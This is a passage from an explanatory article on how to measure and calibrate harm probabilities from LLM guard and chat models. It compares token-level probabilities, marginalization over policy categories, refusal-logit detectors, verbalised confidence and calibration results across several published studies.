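| Llama-Guard | 0.755 | 0.182 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.989 | 0.835 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.905 | 0.531 |
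| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.294 | 0.095 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.531 | 0.165 |
| WildGuard | 0.995 | 0.920 |

Liu and colleagues see these answers as evidence of a built-in bias. An empty message is harmless, so Llama-Guard2's 98.9% for "safe" is arguably correct. Aegis-Guard-Defensive called the empty message unsafe, which is harder to justify. Three of the guards also gave the harmless single-word message "unsafe" a harm probability above 0.8. The word itself evidently raised their scores, so they may misjudge posts that discuss safety without endangering anyone.

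A further test replaced the responses to 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts with a space. The three Llama guards had to judge only the response, and an empty response should be safe whatever the prompt. After the harmless prompts, each guard gave "safe" an average probability of 0.62 or 0.63. After the harmful prompts, the average was 0.290 for Llama-Guard, 0.215 for Llama-Guard2 and 0.164 for Llama-Guard3, so the guards were largely judging the prompt. The GPT-4 results suggest that a plain refusal prevents this, but a short or evasive answer to a harmful question might still get a high harm probability.

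Martin and Roger found that fine-tuning can also make a model answer a different question from the one in its prompt. A model they trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks also flagged conversations about chemical harm and misinformation, although the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. When they asked whether the user was French, the model still answered "yes" for the kinds of harmful conversation in its training data. Treating the probability of "yes" as an answer to the written question would therefore have been a mistake. Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both faults.

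### Several categories of harm

After answering "unsafe", a guard model such as Llama Guard lists the codes of the policy categories the text violates, for example "S1, S3". A platform may want a probability for each category, but the model produces only a sequence of tokens. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) compares three ways to get these probabilities.

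Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9. If it writes "unsafe", the next code is S1 with probability 0.7 or S3 with probability 0.3. After S1 it adds S3 with probability 0.4, and after S3 it adds S1 with probability 0.5. Otherwise it stops. The invented guard then has five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| safe | 0.100 |
| unsafe, S1 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378 |
| unsafe, S1, S3 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252 |
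| unsafe, S3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135 |
| unsafe, S3, S1 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135 |

If the guard always writes the most probable next token, it writes "unsafe, S1" and stops. The three estimates are:

- The conditional probability is the probability of the code at the step where the guard writes it, given everything before it. For S1 this is 0.7. When a code spans two tokens, such as "S" and "1", Praharaj and Kasundra use the probability of the last one.
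- The joint probability multiplies the probabilities of all tokens up to and including the code. For S1 this is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.
- The marginal probability adds up the probabilities of all outputs that contain the code. For S1 this is 0.378 + 0.252 + 0.135 = 0.765.

The guard never wrote S3, so the conditional and joint methods give no probability for it. Its marginal probability is 0.522, which means that outputs containing S3 account for more than half of the total probability across the guard's possible outputs.

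The conditional probability is also hard to interpret when a text violates several rules. Softmax makes the probabilities at each step sum to 1, so S1 can gain probability only if something else loses it. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama 3 models that labelled texts with emotions or moral values. At each step, the larger and fine-tuned models usually gave one label a probability near 1 and the others almost none, even labels they named later. On one set of tweets, the label with the second-highest probability at the first step was not the next one named in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. Ma and colleagues did not test guard models, but guards generate their category codes in the same way.

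The number of possible outputs grows too quickly to add up all their probabilities, so Praharaj and Kasundra search only part of the tree. At each step they follow the most probable tokens that together cover, for example, 99% of the probability. They abandon very improbable branches and limit the length of the output. They tested the three estimates on about 2,300 synthetic texts and on BeaverTails. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over categories.

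| Model and dataset | Conditional | Joint | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, synthetic | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 2, BeaverTails | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3, synthetic | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, synthetic | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.934 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTails | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.809 |

The marginal probability ranked texts best in every case. The models' category labels improved less. For Llama Guard 3, the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that were correct with the share of true labels that were found, rose from 0.701 to 0.768 on the synthetic texts and from 0.418 to 0.449 on BeaverTails. Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model without special safety training, ranked texts slightly better than either guard model.

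Praharaj and Kasundra designed each synthetic text to violate at least two or three categories, and used other language models to check the labels. The synthetic results therefore show only whether a model can tell one kind of harm from another. They also did not measure calibration, so a marginal probability of 0.8 may not mean that the category applies 80% of the time. The method may be too slow for live moderation because it follows many possible outputs for each text.

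### Refusal as an implied judgement

A chat model's refusal to answer a prompt suggests that the prompt is harmful. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) used refusals to detect toxic prompts without asking the model whether they were toxic. They first collected 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages users sent to a chatbot. The share of refusals was usually much higher for toxic prompts.

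Generating 100 answers to every prompt takes too much computation to be practical, and counting refusals is imprecise. The model appears to have refused a few harmless prompts all 100 times, so they could not be separated from toxic prompts that it also always refused. When Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 1% of harmless prompts exceeded it, counting refusals detected no toxic prompts.

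Refusals often begin with the same few tokens, so the logits for the first token of the answer contain much of the same information, and the model only has to process the prompt once. At the same threshold of 1%, the logit of "Sorry" detected 9% of the toxic prompts, "Cannot" 13% and "I" 31%.

Hu and colleagues' final detector, MULI, uses every token that could begin the answer. It converts each token's probability q to log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), and puts these values on a common scale. A logistic regression fitted to labelled prompts then gives each token a weight, with a penalty that keeps most weights close to zero. They trained it on 5,082 ToxicChat prompts and tested it on another 5,083. The table shows the share of toxic prompts caught for each limit on the share of harmless prompts flagged by mistake. Llama Guard's score is the difference between its logits for "unsafe" and "safe".

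| Harmless prompts flagged | MULI | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 81.2% | 49.7% | 39.0% |
| At most 0.1% | 42.5% | 5.3% | 6.1% |

The second row is imprecise because the test set has only 4,721 harmless prompts, so the four or five highest-scoring ones determine the threshold. Hu and colleagues had also trained MULI on prompts from the same source. When they trained it on a different collection, it still caught 33.4% of the toxic ToxicChat prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate.

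MULI caught only 1.1% of toxic prompts at the 1% threshold when it used plain probabilities instead of log-odds. Log probabilities and raw logits worked about as well as log-odds. A refusal token's probability can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand without changing what the model writes. This rise adds less than 0.001 to the probability but about 7 to the log-odds.

The probability that Llama 2 refuses a prompt is not the probability that the prompt is harmful, because the model refuses according to its developer's policy, which may differ from a platform's. The harmless ToxicChat prompts that scored highest were requests for flirtatious or risqué text. MULI should reduce this problem because it learns from a platform's own labels. Hu and colleagues reported how well it separates harmful from harmless prompts, but not whether its probabilities are calibrated.

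It is also unclear how much MULI's success depends on the model's tendency to refuse. Models that resisted attacks better generally made better detectors, which is consistent with refusal playing a role. But a version built on GPT-2, a 2019 model without safety training, caught 9.4% of toxic prompts at the 0.1% threshold, more than Llama Guard, so the first-token logits probably also reflect a prompt's topic and style.

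### Reasoning before the verdict

Some models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, so the probability of "unsafe" depends on that reasoning as well as on the text being judged. Suppose 60% of the arguments a model might write lead it to give "unsafe" a probability of 0.99, and the other 40% lead it to give "unsafe" a probability of 0.01. Averaged over all these arguments, the harm probability is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, but reading the label tokens after a single argument gives either 0.99 or 0.01.

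Chegini and colleagues observed this shift by interrupting models after each token of their reasoning and reading the label probabilities. In one example, the harm probability for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all harmless messages that a model had flagged as harmful, the probability rose steadily as the reasoning continued.

They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge safety and tested it on nine benchmark sets with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the verdicts more accurate overall. But when the model was allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, it caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model without this fine-tuning, caught 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it.

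This loss occurs because, after reasoning, some harmless texts score as high as the clearly harmful ones. A platform could correct for extreme scores alone by moving its threshold from 0.9 to 0.999, but a threshold that excludes these harmless texts also excludes many of the harmful ones. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its result on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%. Even with such instructions, models generally did better at this threshold without reasoning.

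Martin and Roger use label probabilities only when the model answers immediately. When the model reasons first, they ask it to write a score from 0 to 100 instead because, they say, the label probabilities no longer reflect its confidence.

### When the probabilities are hidden

Some closed models do not provide logits, as Liu and colleagues point out. If an API reveals only the few most probable tokens, "unsafe" may be missing from the list when the model is confident that a text is safe. The user then knows only that the probability of "unsafe" is lower than those shown.

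Users can still estimate the model's harm probability by submitting the same text many times and counting the verdicts, provided that the API samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. If that probability is 0.9, an estimate from 100 runs will typically be off by two or three hundredths. But if one text has a probability of 0.001 and another has 0.0001, all 100 verdicts will usually be "safe" for both, so the counts won't distinguish them.

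## Probabilities the model states in words or numbers

Users can ask a chat model for a probability even if the API hides the token probabilities. The model writes "85" as it writes any other word, by choosing a likely next token, and it need not derive the number from the probabilities it assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". The number therefore depends on the wording of the request, the scale offered and what the model has already written.

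### Two prompts for one post

Suppose a platform forbids threats of violence, and a football fan posts "we are going to destroy you on Saturday". One prompt asks for a harm probability:

> Our policy forbids threats of violence. What is the probability that the post below breaks this policy? Reply with one whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means it certainly does not and 100 means it certainly does.

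Another asks for confidence in a verdict:

> Our policy forbids threats of violence. Does the post below break this policy? Reply "yes" or "no", then give the probability that your answer is correct, from 50 to 100.

If the model answers the first prompt with 20, the consistent answer to the second is "no, 80". But the model writes the two replies separately, so it might write "no, 95" instead. The lower limit of 50 rules out replies such as "no, 30", which could mean either a 30% chance that the verdict is right or a 30% chance that the post breaks the policy.

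The prompt should also say which end of the scale means more likely. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) defined 0, 50 and 100 in every prompt that asked for a number, because models in preliminary tests sometimes gave higher numbers to less likely events. Even with these definitions, GPT-5.4-nano once gave an "impossible" event a 90% chance when it also had to explain its answer.

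The method used to convert a rating to a probability affects the result. On a scale from 1 to 10, such as Hu's, an 8 becomes 0.80 if it is divided by ten, but 0.78 if the scale is converted so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. The number of points on the scale seems to matter less. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for their confidence from 0 to 100 and again from 0 to 9. The two scales would have helped a user set aside wrong verdicts about equally well.

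A model can write its number before or after its reasons. In the main experiments of *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs* (Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues, 2025), the prompt asks for a probability for each class, then the reasons, then the decision and finally the probability that the decision is correct. The class probabilities cannot draw on the reasons unless the model has reasoned before starting its reply. The final probability can, but the reasons and the final probability may be skewed towards supporting the class probabilities already written.

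Asking for an explanation can change the number a model gives. Petridis and colleagues' prompt asked for the number before the explanation, yet most models' numbers varied less from run to run when the prompt asked for an explanation than when it didn't. But the numbers also differed more between models. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes did the wrong task. In one run it gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the exact text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

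### GPT-3 learns to state its confidence

Lin and colleagues introduced the term "verbalised probability" in 2022. They measured GPT-3's success rate on each type of question, including simple arithmetic, which it often got wrong. Then they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of its own answers, mostly to addition and subtraction problems. Each answer was followed by the model's success rate on that type of question, such as "Confidence: 19%", whether or not that particular answer was right.

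One of the two other sets of questions used to test GPT-3 allowed several correct answers, for example "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3 found these questions easier, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% in training, so to be well calibrated it had to state much higher confidence than it had learned to. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for always giving the fixed confidence level that worked best on the training questions (lower is better). GPT-3 was still underconfident.

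The other set contained multiplication and division. The model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.155 on this set, no better than the constant's 0.153, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.190 for the model and 0.085 for the constant. Lin and colleagues point out that a constant should do well here, because the questions were about as hard as the training questions. Their conclusion that the model stays "moderately calibrated" on unfamiliar questions therefore rests mainly on the first set.

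A fine-tuned GPT-3 did about as well when it stated its confidence in five verbal levels as when it used percentages. Names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", so the model did not need the ordinary meanings of the words.

The experiment is dated because current chat models state probabilities without such training. Few questions about harm also have answers as easy to check as those to arithmetic problems. But Lin and colleagues also noticed that the fine-tuned model seemed to write a percentage only if that exact percentage had appeared in its training data. Newer models also use only a few of the numbers available.

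### A preference for round numbers

Beyazit and colleagues asked three models for class probabilities on 11 yes/no tasks, from sentiment classification to heart disease detection. Over roughly 42,000 items, Claude 3 Sonnet used 16 different values, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used 21, and Amazon's Nova Pro used 23. The same Qwen model's token probabilities took 41,671 different values.

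With 16 values, a platform has only about 16 thresholds to choose from. If removing everything at 0.90 or above takes down too many harmless posts and the next value in use is 0.95, a threshold of 0.92 would remove the same posts as 0.95. Beyazit and colleagues measure this with "operational granularity", the smallest adjustment that a user can make anywhere along a scale. Claude's granularity for recall, the share of positive items found, was 0.45, so a user who wanted to raise recall by five points might have had no threshold that did so.

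Most of the stated probabilities ended in 0 or 5, while the first decimal was spread over all the digits, slightly favoring the extremes. Beyazit and colleagues suggest that the models learned this rounding from people, who also prefer round numbers. They did not test this by changing the training data, but they did test whether models round more when the prompt leaves open how to arrive at a number. They gave Qwen increasingly detailed instructions, up to choosing features of the input, giving each a weight and calculating a score. The number of different values rose from 28 to 89 and then to 179, but the model's ranking got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.792 to 0.748 and then to 0.663. The extra digits came from arithmetic on features and weights that the model had made up.

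Simpler changes to the prompt, such as a scale from 0 to 100 or twenty examples of precise scores, hardly increased the number of distinct values. Beyazit and colleagues therefore tried methods that adjust the stated probabilities afterwards. The simplest adds random noise that is too small to move a score to the next value in use. If the model uses 0.90 and 0.95 with nothing in between, each item at 0.90 gets a random score between the two. Another method trains a small neural network on labelled items to compute a new score from the stated probabilities and some noise, without the text itself as input.

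The table gives their results for the 11 datasets combined. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method finds more of the positive items with fewer false alarms.

| Method | Calls per item | Different values | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 1 | 15 | 0.73 |
| Verdict first, confidence in a second call | 2 | 16 | 0.72 |
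| The same, with written reasoning | 2 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Share of 20 sampled verdicts | 20 | 97 | 0.73 |
| Average of 20 stated probabilities | 20 | 2,291 | 0.78 |
| Stated probability plus noise | 1 | 18,673 | 0.72 |
| Trained network, one stated probability | 1 | 20,596 | 0.74 |
| Trained network, two stated probabilities | 2 | 20,607 | 0.79 |

Adding random noise to the stated probabilities creates thousands of possible thresholds but adds no information about the posts. Among posts rated 0.90, chance decides which end up above 0.92. This could still be useful to a platform whose moderators can review exactly 500 posts a day, because it fills the quota without favouring any of the tied posts. But a user whose post is removed because of the noise would have good reason to complain.

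Averaging repeated answers adds information, since a model whose answers vary between 0.7 and 0.9 gets a lower average than one that always answers 0.9. The network with two stated probabilities did about as well as the average of 20 answers, with a tenth of the calls. Its result has an error margin of 0.05, so it may not be better than that average. It also needs labelled examples from the task.

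### Weighting each possible digit

If the API returns token probabilities, a platform can recover finer values from a single reply. Merdjanovska and colleagues' method, verbalization logprobs, weights each digit the model could have written by its token probability and adds up the results.

Suppose a model states its confidence as one digit from 0 to 9, and for one text it gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1. It will usually write 9, but the weighted mean is 9 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 = 8.3. If it gives 9 a probability of 0.95 and 8 a probability of 0.05 for another text, it will again usually write 9, but the mean is 8.95. Dividing by 9 turns the two means into 0.92 and 0.99, so the weighted mean separates two texts that had the same stated confidence.

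For a two-digit number the formula is:

confidence = Σ_d 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ_d d × P(second digit is d)

With the same probabilities for the first digit, the first sum is 83. If the model then writes 9 and gives probabilities of 0.8 to 5 and 0.2 to 0 for the next digit, the second sum is 4 and the confidence is 87%. An exact calculation would also include the digits that would have followed an 8 or a 5, but the API returns probabilities only for the digits that could follow the 9 the model wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this approximation because the first digit largely determines the result.

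In 2022, Lin and colleagues used a similar weighted sum over GPT-3's five most probable tokens. With this method and 50 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as it was after fine-tuning.

The two-digit formula suits confidence in a verdict, which is seldom below 10%. But the harm probability for an innocent post may well be "2", which doesn't fit the formula, and neither does "100". A platform could always ask for two digits, from 00 to 99.

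### How the scoring method changes the ranking

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, none of them about harm: two of film reviews to sort by sentiment, one of questions to sort by topic, and one of search queries paired with products to rate for relevance. Their main measure is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). It resembles the AURC but averages the accuracy of the remaining verdicts instead of their error rate, so higher is better.

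When many verdicts share the same confidence, the curve has only a few points, and the researcher must choose how to connect them. Suppose a model gives four sampled verdicts on each text. All four agree on 90% of the texts, and the model is right on 70% of those. A user can set aside the other 10%, but no threshold separates the remaining texts from one another. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy at 0.70 for the rest of the curve. Linear interpolation draws a straight line from 0.70 to 1.00, the accuracy assigned by convention when no verdicts are left. The average accuracy along this line is 0.85, which no user could obtain by setting a threshold.

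The results for Qwen3-32B show how much this matters. "Top five" is the share of confidence values that are among the five most common.

| Source of the confidence | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled verdicts | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated confidence for the two likeliest labels | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
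| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Probability of the label token | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |
| Verbalization logprobs | – | 0.736 | 1% |

Agreement among samples ranks first among the original five methods with linear interpolation and last with stepwise interpolation. Merdjanovska and colleagues found linear interpolation in the published code of several earlier studies, so some rankings in the literature may have the same flaw.

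Verbalization logprobs scored 2.3 points higher than the plain stated confidence. Much of this gain probably comes from having more thresholds, because AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. Asking for the two most likely labels gave better AUROC (0.689) and ECE (0.202), but still gave the user few thresholds to choose from.

On one of the film-review sets, Qwen stated only eight different confidence values across 872 reviews, and more than half of them were exactly 95%, which left few thresholds to choose from. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of verdicts gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. To get above 98%, the user had to move to the next threshold and set aside 39.7%. With verbalization logprobs, setting aside 28.1% was enough to get above 98%.

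The models still gave round numbers when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised the AUARC of stated confidence from 0.713 to 0.739 for Qwen and from 0.771 to 0.794 for Claude. But the AUARC of random confidence values also rose, by 0.022 for Qwen and 0.051 for Claude, which can only be because the verdicts became more accurate. So the stated confidence was probably not much more informative than before.

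### What models mean by "likely"

A model may also answer in words, such as "this post is unlikely to be harmful". In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski describes a quiz with more than 5,000 participants, who disagreed widely about what such phrases mean. A model's use of these phrases can therefore match people's only on average.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought this was. They scored each answer by the share of people who had chosen the same number for that phrase. A typical person scored 17.6%, GPT-4 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%. Always choosing the most common human answer would have scored 27.6%. Seven of the ten models did better than a typical person,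 but OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B scored 11.1% and 8.1%.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, got a less favourable result. GPT-3.5's numbers differed significantly from those of 123 people for 11 of 17 phrases, and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4 agreed with people on "almost certain" and "about even", but its median for "likely" was 15 points away from theirs. The two studies are compatible because people's answers vary so much that a model can be closer to the crowd than most individuals are and still have a different median.

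The language of the prompt can matter even more. When Tang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, the median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and by 40 for GPT-4. One possible reason is that a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

Petridis and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used averages from 20 older studies of people as their benchmark. On average, the models put the eleven phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other phrases higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

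The models' numbers were also higher for "unlikely" and "improbable". If a model uses these words for the same probabilities in its own writing, a moderator who reads "unlikely to be harmful" will assume a lower risk than the number the model gives for the phrase. The gap may be somewhat larger for negative phrases than for "likely" and "probable", but the difference was only about two points, and Petridis and colleagues do not consider it established.

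Researchers tested whether models use phrases consistently by giving each model a number from 0 to 100, asking for a matching phrase, and then asking in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. A model that always returned 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15.0, Mistral-7B by 27.0 and Llama 3 8B by 27.7. Mistral's answers were indistinguishable from chance. Many studies of harm judgements use models about the size of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, and those models' phrases should be tested this way before they are converted into probabilities.

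A model's own opinion of a claim can also affect how it interprets someone else's probability phrase. Belem and colleagues repeated their test with general-knowledge statements, half of them false. The six best models gave the same phrase a number 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false, and up to 49.5 points lower for "possible". The difference was much smaller for people. Suppose one model reports that a post is "possibly a threat" and a second model turns that into a number. If the second model can see the post and judges it harmless, it may give a lower number than the first model would have given.

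## Which of the two kinds of probability is better

In 2023, stated probabilities looked like the better choice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chat models to give answers people prefer, seemed to make their token probabilities less well calibrated. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) found that the probabilities these models stated in their answers were usually closer to their actual accuracy than their token probabilities were.

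Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on factual questions, none of which asked for harm judgements: 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They couldn't get token probabilities from many of the models, so they asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as the model's probability. The table compares the ECE of this share with the ECE of a single stated probability.

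| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

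The stated probability had a lower ECE than the token-level probability in 12 of the 15 comparisons. A single stated probability halved the ECE in only three, all on TriviaQA, although Tian and colleagues say that stated probabilities often halve it. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each halved it in eight. Listing alternatives cannot help as much in a harm prompt, because a yes/no verdict has only two possible answers.

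Stated probabilities had no such lead in ranking answers. When Tian and colleagues measured how accurate the models were on the answers they were most confident about, a single stated probability beat the sampled share in only 8 of the 15 comparisons. The sampled share is also only a rough substitute for a token-level probability, because ten samples can only give multiples of 0.1. The default settings for the Claude models also excluded the least likely tokens, which probably made repeated answers agree too often.

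Later tests on factual questions gave mixed results. 石井, 井之上 and colleagues found in *LLM確信度推定の実証分析* that some ways of asking for a probability beat agreement among samples on simple questions. On multi-step questions, the result depended on the model, and some models did worse.

### Both probabilities on the same harm judgements

Hu's Safety-Flag tests the two kinds of probability on harm judgements directly. It takes 198 to 200 texts from each of seven benchmarks, about half of them harmful:

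- BeaverTails: questions with a model's answers
- XSTest: harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and unsafe counterparts
- Ethics: descriptions of moral and immoral actions
- WildGuard: prompts, some of them written to get past safety training
- Aegis: users' prompts and conversations
- ToxiChat: offensive and inoffensive dialogue
- ToxiGen: statements about social groups

Six chat models with 7 to 32 billion parameters chose between flagging the text (A) and not flagging it (B), and stated their confidence in the same reply. The table gives the results for all seven benchmarks together. A useless ranking would have an AURC equal to the error rate.

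| Chat model | Error rate | ECE, token-level | ECE, stated | AURC, token-level | AURC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 |

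For all six models, stated confidence has the lower ECE, but token-level confidence is better at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. Both can be true because ECE depends on how high the scores are, while AURC depends only on their order. Hu reports an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74% across the six models. The 94% must refer to token-level confidence, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the average ECE, which is only 0.11 for stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore averaged at most 85%, which is closer to the models' accuracy than 94% is, whether or not they stated lower confidence in their wrong verdicts.

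Stated confidence can be better calibrated even when token-level confidence is better at identifying likely errors. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts, 75 of them correct, and states a confidence of 0.75 every time. Its stated confidence has an ECE of 0. Its token-level confidence is 0.99 on 50 verdicts, of which 48 are correct, and 0.95 on the other 50, of which 27 are correct, so it averages 0.97 and has an ECE of 0.22. But if moderators review the 50 verdicts at 0.95, the error rate among the rest is 4%. They can't use stated confidence to choose which verdicts to review because it is always the same, and reviewing a random half would leave an error rate of about 25% among the rest.

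OLMo comes close to this case. Its stated confidence has the lowest ECE in the table, 0.040, yet its AURC of 0.305 is barely better than the 0.322 of a random ranking.

Some of the difference in ranking may come from the 1-to-10 scale for stated confidence, which gives many verdicts the same score. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that how ties are treated can change which method looks best, so a finer scale might narrow the gap. Hu also asked for five answers to each item and ranked verdicts by how often the answers agreed. This did worse than token-level confidence for every model, and worse than stated confidence for every model except OLMo, where the two were almost equal.

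For a platform, the choice depends on whether it has labelled examples. Without them, a stated 0.8 is safer to take at face value than a token-level 0.8. With them, token-level confidence is better, because Hu removed most of its overconfidence by fitting one number per model, without losing its better ranking. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis that similarly concluded that token probabilities are more accurate but need a calibrated threshold, while stated confidence gives a reasonable signal without any setup. The paper's own moderation system uses both as inputs to a second model that predicts whether the verdict is correct.

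### False alarms, misses and the order of the options

Neither kind of confidence indicates which mistakes a model tends to make. The table shows the typical mistakes of the same six models, along with the error rate that remains after moderators review the half of the verdicts with the lowest token-level confidence.

| Chat model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | Error rate after half are reviewed |
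|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 33.2% |

Llama and OLMo fail in opposite directions. Llama flagged every harmless text in Ethics and 97% of those in XSTest. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful texts in BeaverTails, although it has the lowest pooled ECE of the five models that Hu ranks. (Qwen2.5-32B is unranked because Hu ran it only once and at mixed numerical precision.)

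Reviewing the least confident judgements beat reviewing at random for every model. It cut Qwen2.5-32B's error rate by about two thirds, but OLMo's by less than a quarter. OLMo's error rate fell further, to 19.3%, when Hu set aside the least confident half within each benchmark. A single threshold for all content therefore suited OLMo badly, presumably because it was confident on some benchmarks where it was often wrong.

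Hu also compares the models' weighted error at different base rates. If 1% of texts are harmful and a miss counts as much as a false alarm, OLMo has the lowest average error of the six, at 0.99 × 0.098 + 0.01 × 0.541 = 0.102 per text, because it seldom flags anything. But flagging nothing at all would give an average error of only 0.01. Even if a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, flagging nothing would give a lower weighted error than using OLMo, at 0.10 against 0.15.

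The order of the options accounts for part of these error patterns. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" for four models on three benchmarks. In four of the 12 cases, the swap changed whether the model made more false alarms or more misses. On Ethics, OLMo went from flagging 3% of harmless texts and missing 80% of harmful ones to flagging 73% and missing 2%. Llama still made more false alarms than misses, but its false-alarm rates on the three benchmarks fell from 68–100% to 33–42%. Rewording the instructions without swapping the letters changed the more common error in only one case.

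Token-level confidence is the probability a model assigns to an answer letter, so any preference for one letter affects the score. Hu used the same answer order throughout the calibration tests. Llama's ECE of 0.730 on harmless texts, against 0.030 on harmful ones, therefore depends on that order as well as on the model, and it might have been much lower with the letters swapped.

### Guard models on the same texts

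Four guard models judged the same texts, except those in the Ethics benchmark, because guards are not built to judge everyday morality. Hu read the guards' confidence from their usual answer words, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The figures are averages over the six remaining benchmarks.

| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | ECE, token-level | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six chat models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
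| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |

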